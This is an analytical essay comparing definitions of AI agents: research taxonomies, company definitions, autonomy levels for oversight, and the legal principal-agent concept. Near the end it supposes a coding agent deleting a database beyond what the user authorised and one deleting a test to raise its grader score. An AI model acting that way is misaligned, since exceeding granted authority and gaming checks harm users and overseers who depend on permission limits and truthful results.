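G and E cover Stone and Veloso's goals and actions. Domain knowledge is split between M and Π. A coding agent's notes, for example, belong to M, while the knowledge in its weights belongs to Π. The policy generator uses these to choose a particular action, a step that Stone and Veloso left out. The definition excludes a robot that follows a fixed path, so it would presumably exclude the simple grid-world predator too. It also excludes a language model without memory.

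Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, focuses more on communication among researchers. Bent gives the example of two papers from a prominent AI conference. One used "agents" for language models working together on medical decisions, and the other used it for systems trained to play games such as hide and seek. Researchers may learn little about one kind from tests designed for the other.

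Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, change its environment in a measurable way, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its environment. Systems that meet these requirements can vary in five characteristics: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistency over time), learning and autonomy.

The requirements would exclude thermostats and Holland's puck-collecting robots because neither plans. Bent treats language models with tools as borderline, because whether they qualify depends on how developers have connected the tools and whether the system keeps track of what it is doing.

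Bent doesn't apply the requirements consistently. Bent excludes expert systems, which answer questions using stored rules, partly because they don't learn. But learning isn't one of the three requirements, and Bent counts a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent while saying that it can't improve through experience.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects ways to measure the five characteristics. One measure of tool use gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that used the best tool seven times, misused a tool twice and ignored a better one once would score (7 − 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. However, this score measures skill, and a system that uses tools badly may be no less of an agent.

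OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which could include a payroll program that starts itself each month. Anthropic's definition requires language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which excludes the payroll program and every agent in Stone and Veloso's survey.

Benthall and Clark define "agentic AI" by how businesses use it, as a way of delivering software that carries out several steps of a company's work. They accept that a robot exploring the deep sea on its own would be impressive, but it wouldn't meet their definition. A coding agent that someone uses at home for a hobby apparently wouldn't either.

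### Grading agents for oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) want regulators and developers to match oversight to a system's properties. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, they grade agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can handle). *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026), published in *Nature*, proposes the same four dimensions.

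The efficacy score combines the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in:

| Impact | Simulated | Through people | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only observe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent with complete control of a simulation gets the same score as one with a minor effect on the physical world. The same language model can get very different scores depending on its tools. This is sensible because a model that can only suggest a trade is less dangerous than one that can make it.

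Coding agents are hard to place in the table. An agent that changes a company's live database isn't working in a simulation, doesn't need a person to carry out its decisions and doesn't handle physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the table only as initial guidance, but many of today's agents do this kind of work.

One scale for agents' autonomy adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, which range from none to a car that needs no driver anywhere. The top level for agents is a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

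Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead define autonomy by how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. For a coding agent, these might be:

1. Operator: the user writes the program, and the agent suggests the next line.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent share the work, and the user can take over at any time.
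3. Consultant: the agent does the work but asks for the user's advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck or wants to do something risky.
5. Observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off, but can't guide it.

A developer could build all five from the same model and tools. This usefully separates autonomy from ability, since a very capable agent may still have to ask for permission before every command. The user doesn't have to be a person. An orchestrator, for example, is the user of its subagents.

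Feng and colleagues propose a test that partly undoes this separation between autonomy and competence. An evaluator first lets the agent work alone, then gives it more and more help until it succeeds often enough. The less help it needs, the higher its level of autonomy. But an incompetent agent that never asks for anything would fail when working alone and so be rated lower, even though it is fully autonomous by their definition.

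### Degrees or a yes-or-no line

Many of these authors treat agency, or at least autonomy, as a matter of degree, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) reviews different kinds and levels of agency. This view suits coding agents well. A user can often change a setting so that the agent stops asking before each command. This clearly makes the system more autonomous, but it would be odd if it turned a non-agent into an agent.

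A definition that treats agency as a matter of degree still needs a threshold for what counts as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that an entity with no goal, or no influence on its environment, isn't an agent. Bent requires a system to meet a minimum standard before grading it. A researcher collecting test results for agents also has to decide whether to include each system.

Grading on several dimensions also may not show which of two systems is more of an agent. Suppose one coding agent can carry out only simple requests but works all night without supervision, while another can redesign a large program but needs approval for every change. The first has more autonomy, but the second pursues more complex goals. Ranking them requires deciding how much each dimension counts, and the right weights depend on the purpose. A company worried about unsupervised mistakes would care most about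 autonomy, while one choosing an agent for a difficult project would care more about the complexity of its goals.

A single cut-off is most useful when it follows from a particular decision. For example, a company might require human approval for any agent that can change customer records. The company can apply this rule by checking only one fact about the agent's permissions, without settling what an agent is.

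### The agent in law

The law has a much older definition. Benthall and Clark report that an agent is "a person employed to do or act on behalf of another", who is called the principal. A lawyer is a client's agent in this sense, and economists likewise describe a company director as an agent for the shareholders.

Read literally, this definition excludes all software, since a program isn't a person. If we replace "person" with "system", it includes both the coding agent and the payroll program, and arguably the thermostat, which controls the heater on behalf of the people in the room. It excludes a wild mouse looking for cheese, because the mouse acts only for itself. Barandiaran and colleagues would count the mouse as an agent and exclude the software, because they require an agent to have norms of its own.

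The legal definition is useful for coding agents because it comes with rules about authority. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list principles on the scope of an agent's authority, its duty of loyalty and its power to delegate to subagents. If a coding agent deletes a database, relevant questions under these principles are what the user had authorised and whether that permission extended to the subagent that ran the command.

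Loyalty is harder to apply. Benthall and Clark's summary of the legal view adds that an agent performs in the principal's "best interests". If this were part of the definition, a coding agent that deleted a test to get a higher score from a grader would not be the user's agent. Loyalty makes more sense as a duty that an agent can breach. An estate agent who secretly takes money from a buyer is still the seller's agent, and the seller can sue. A user can't sue a coding agent, so any claim would presumably be against a person or company responsible for it.
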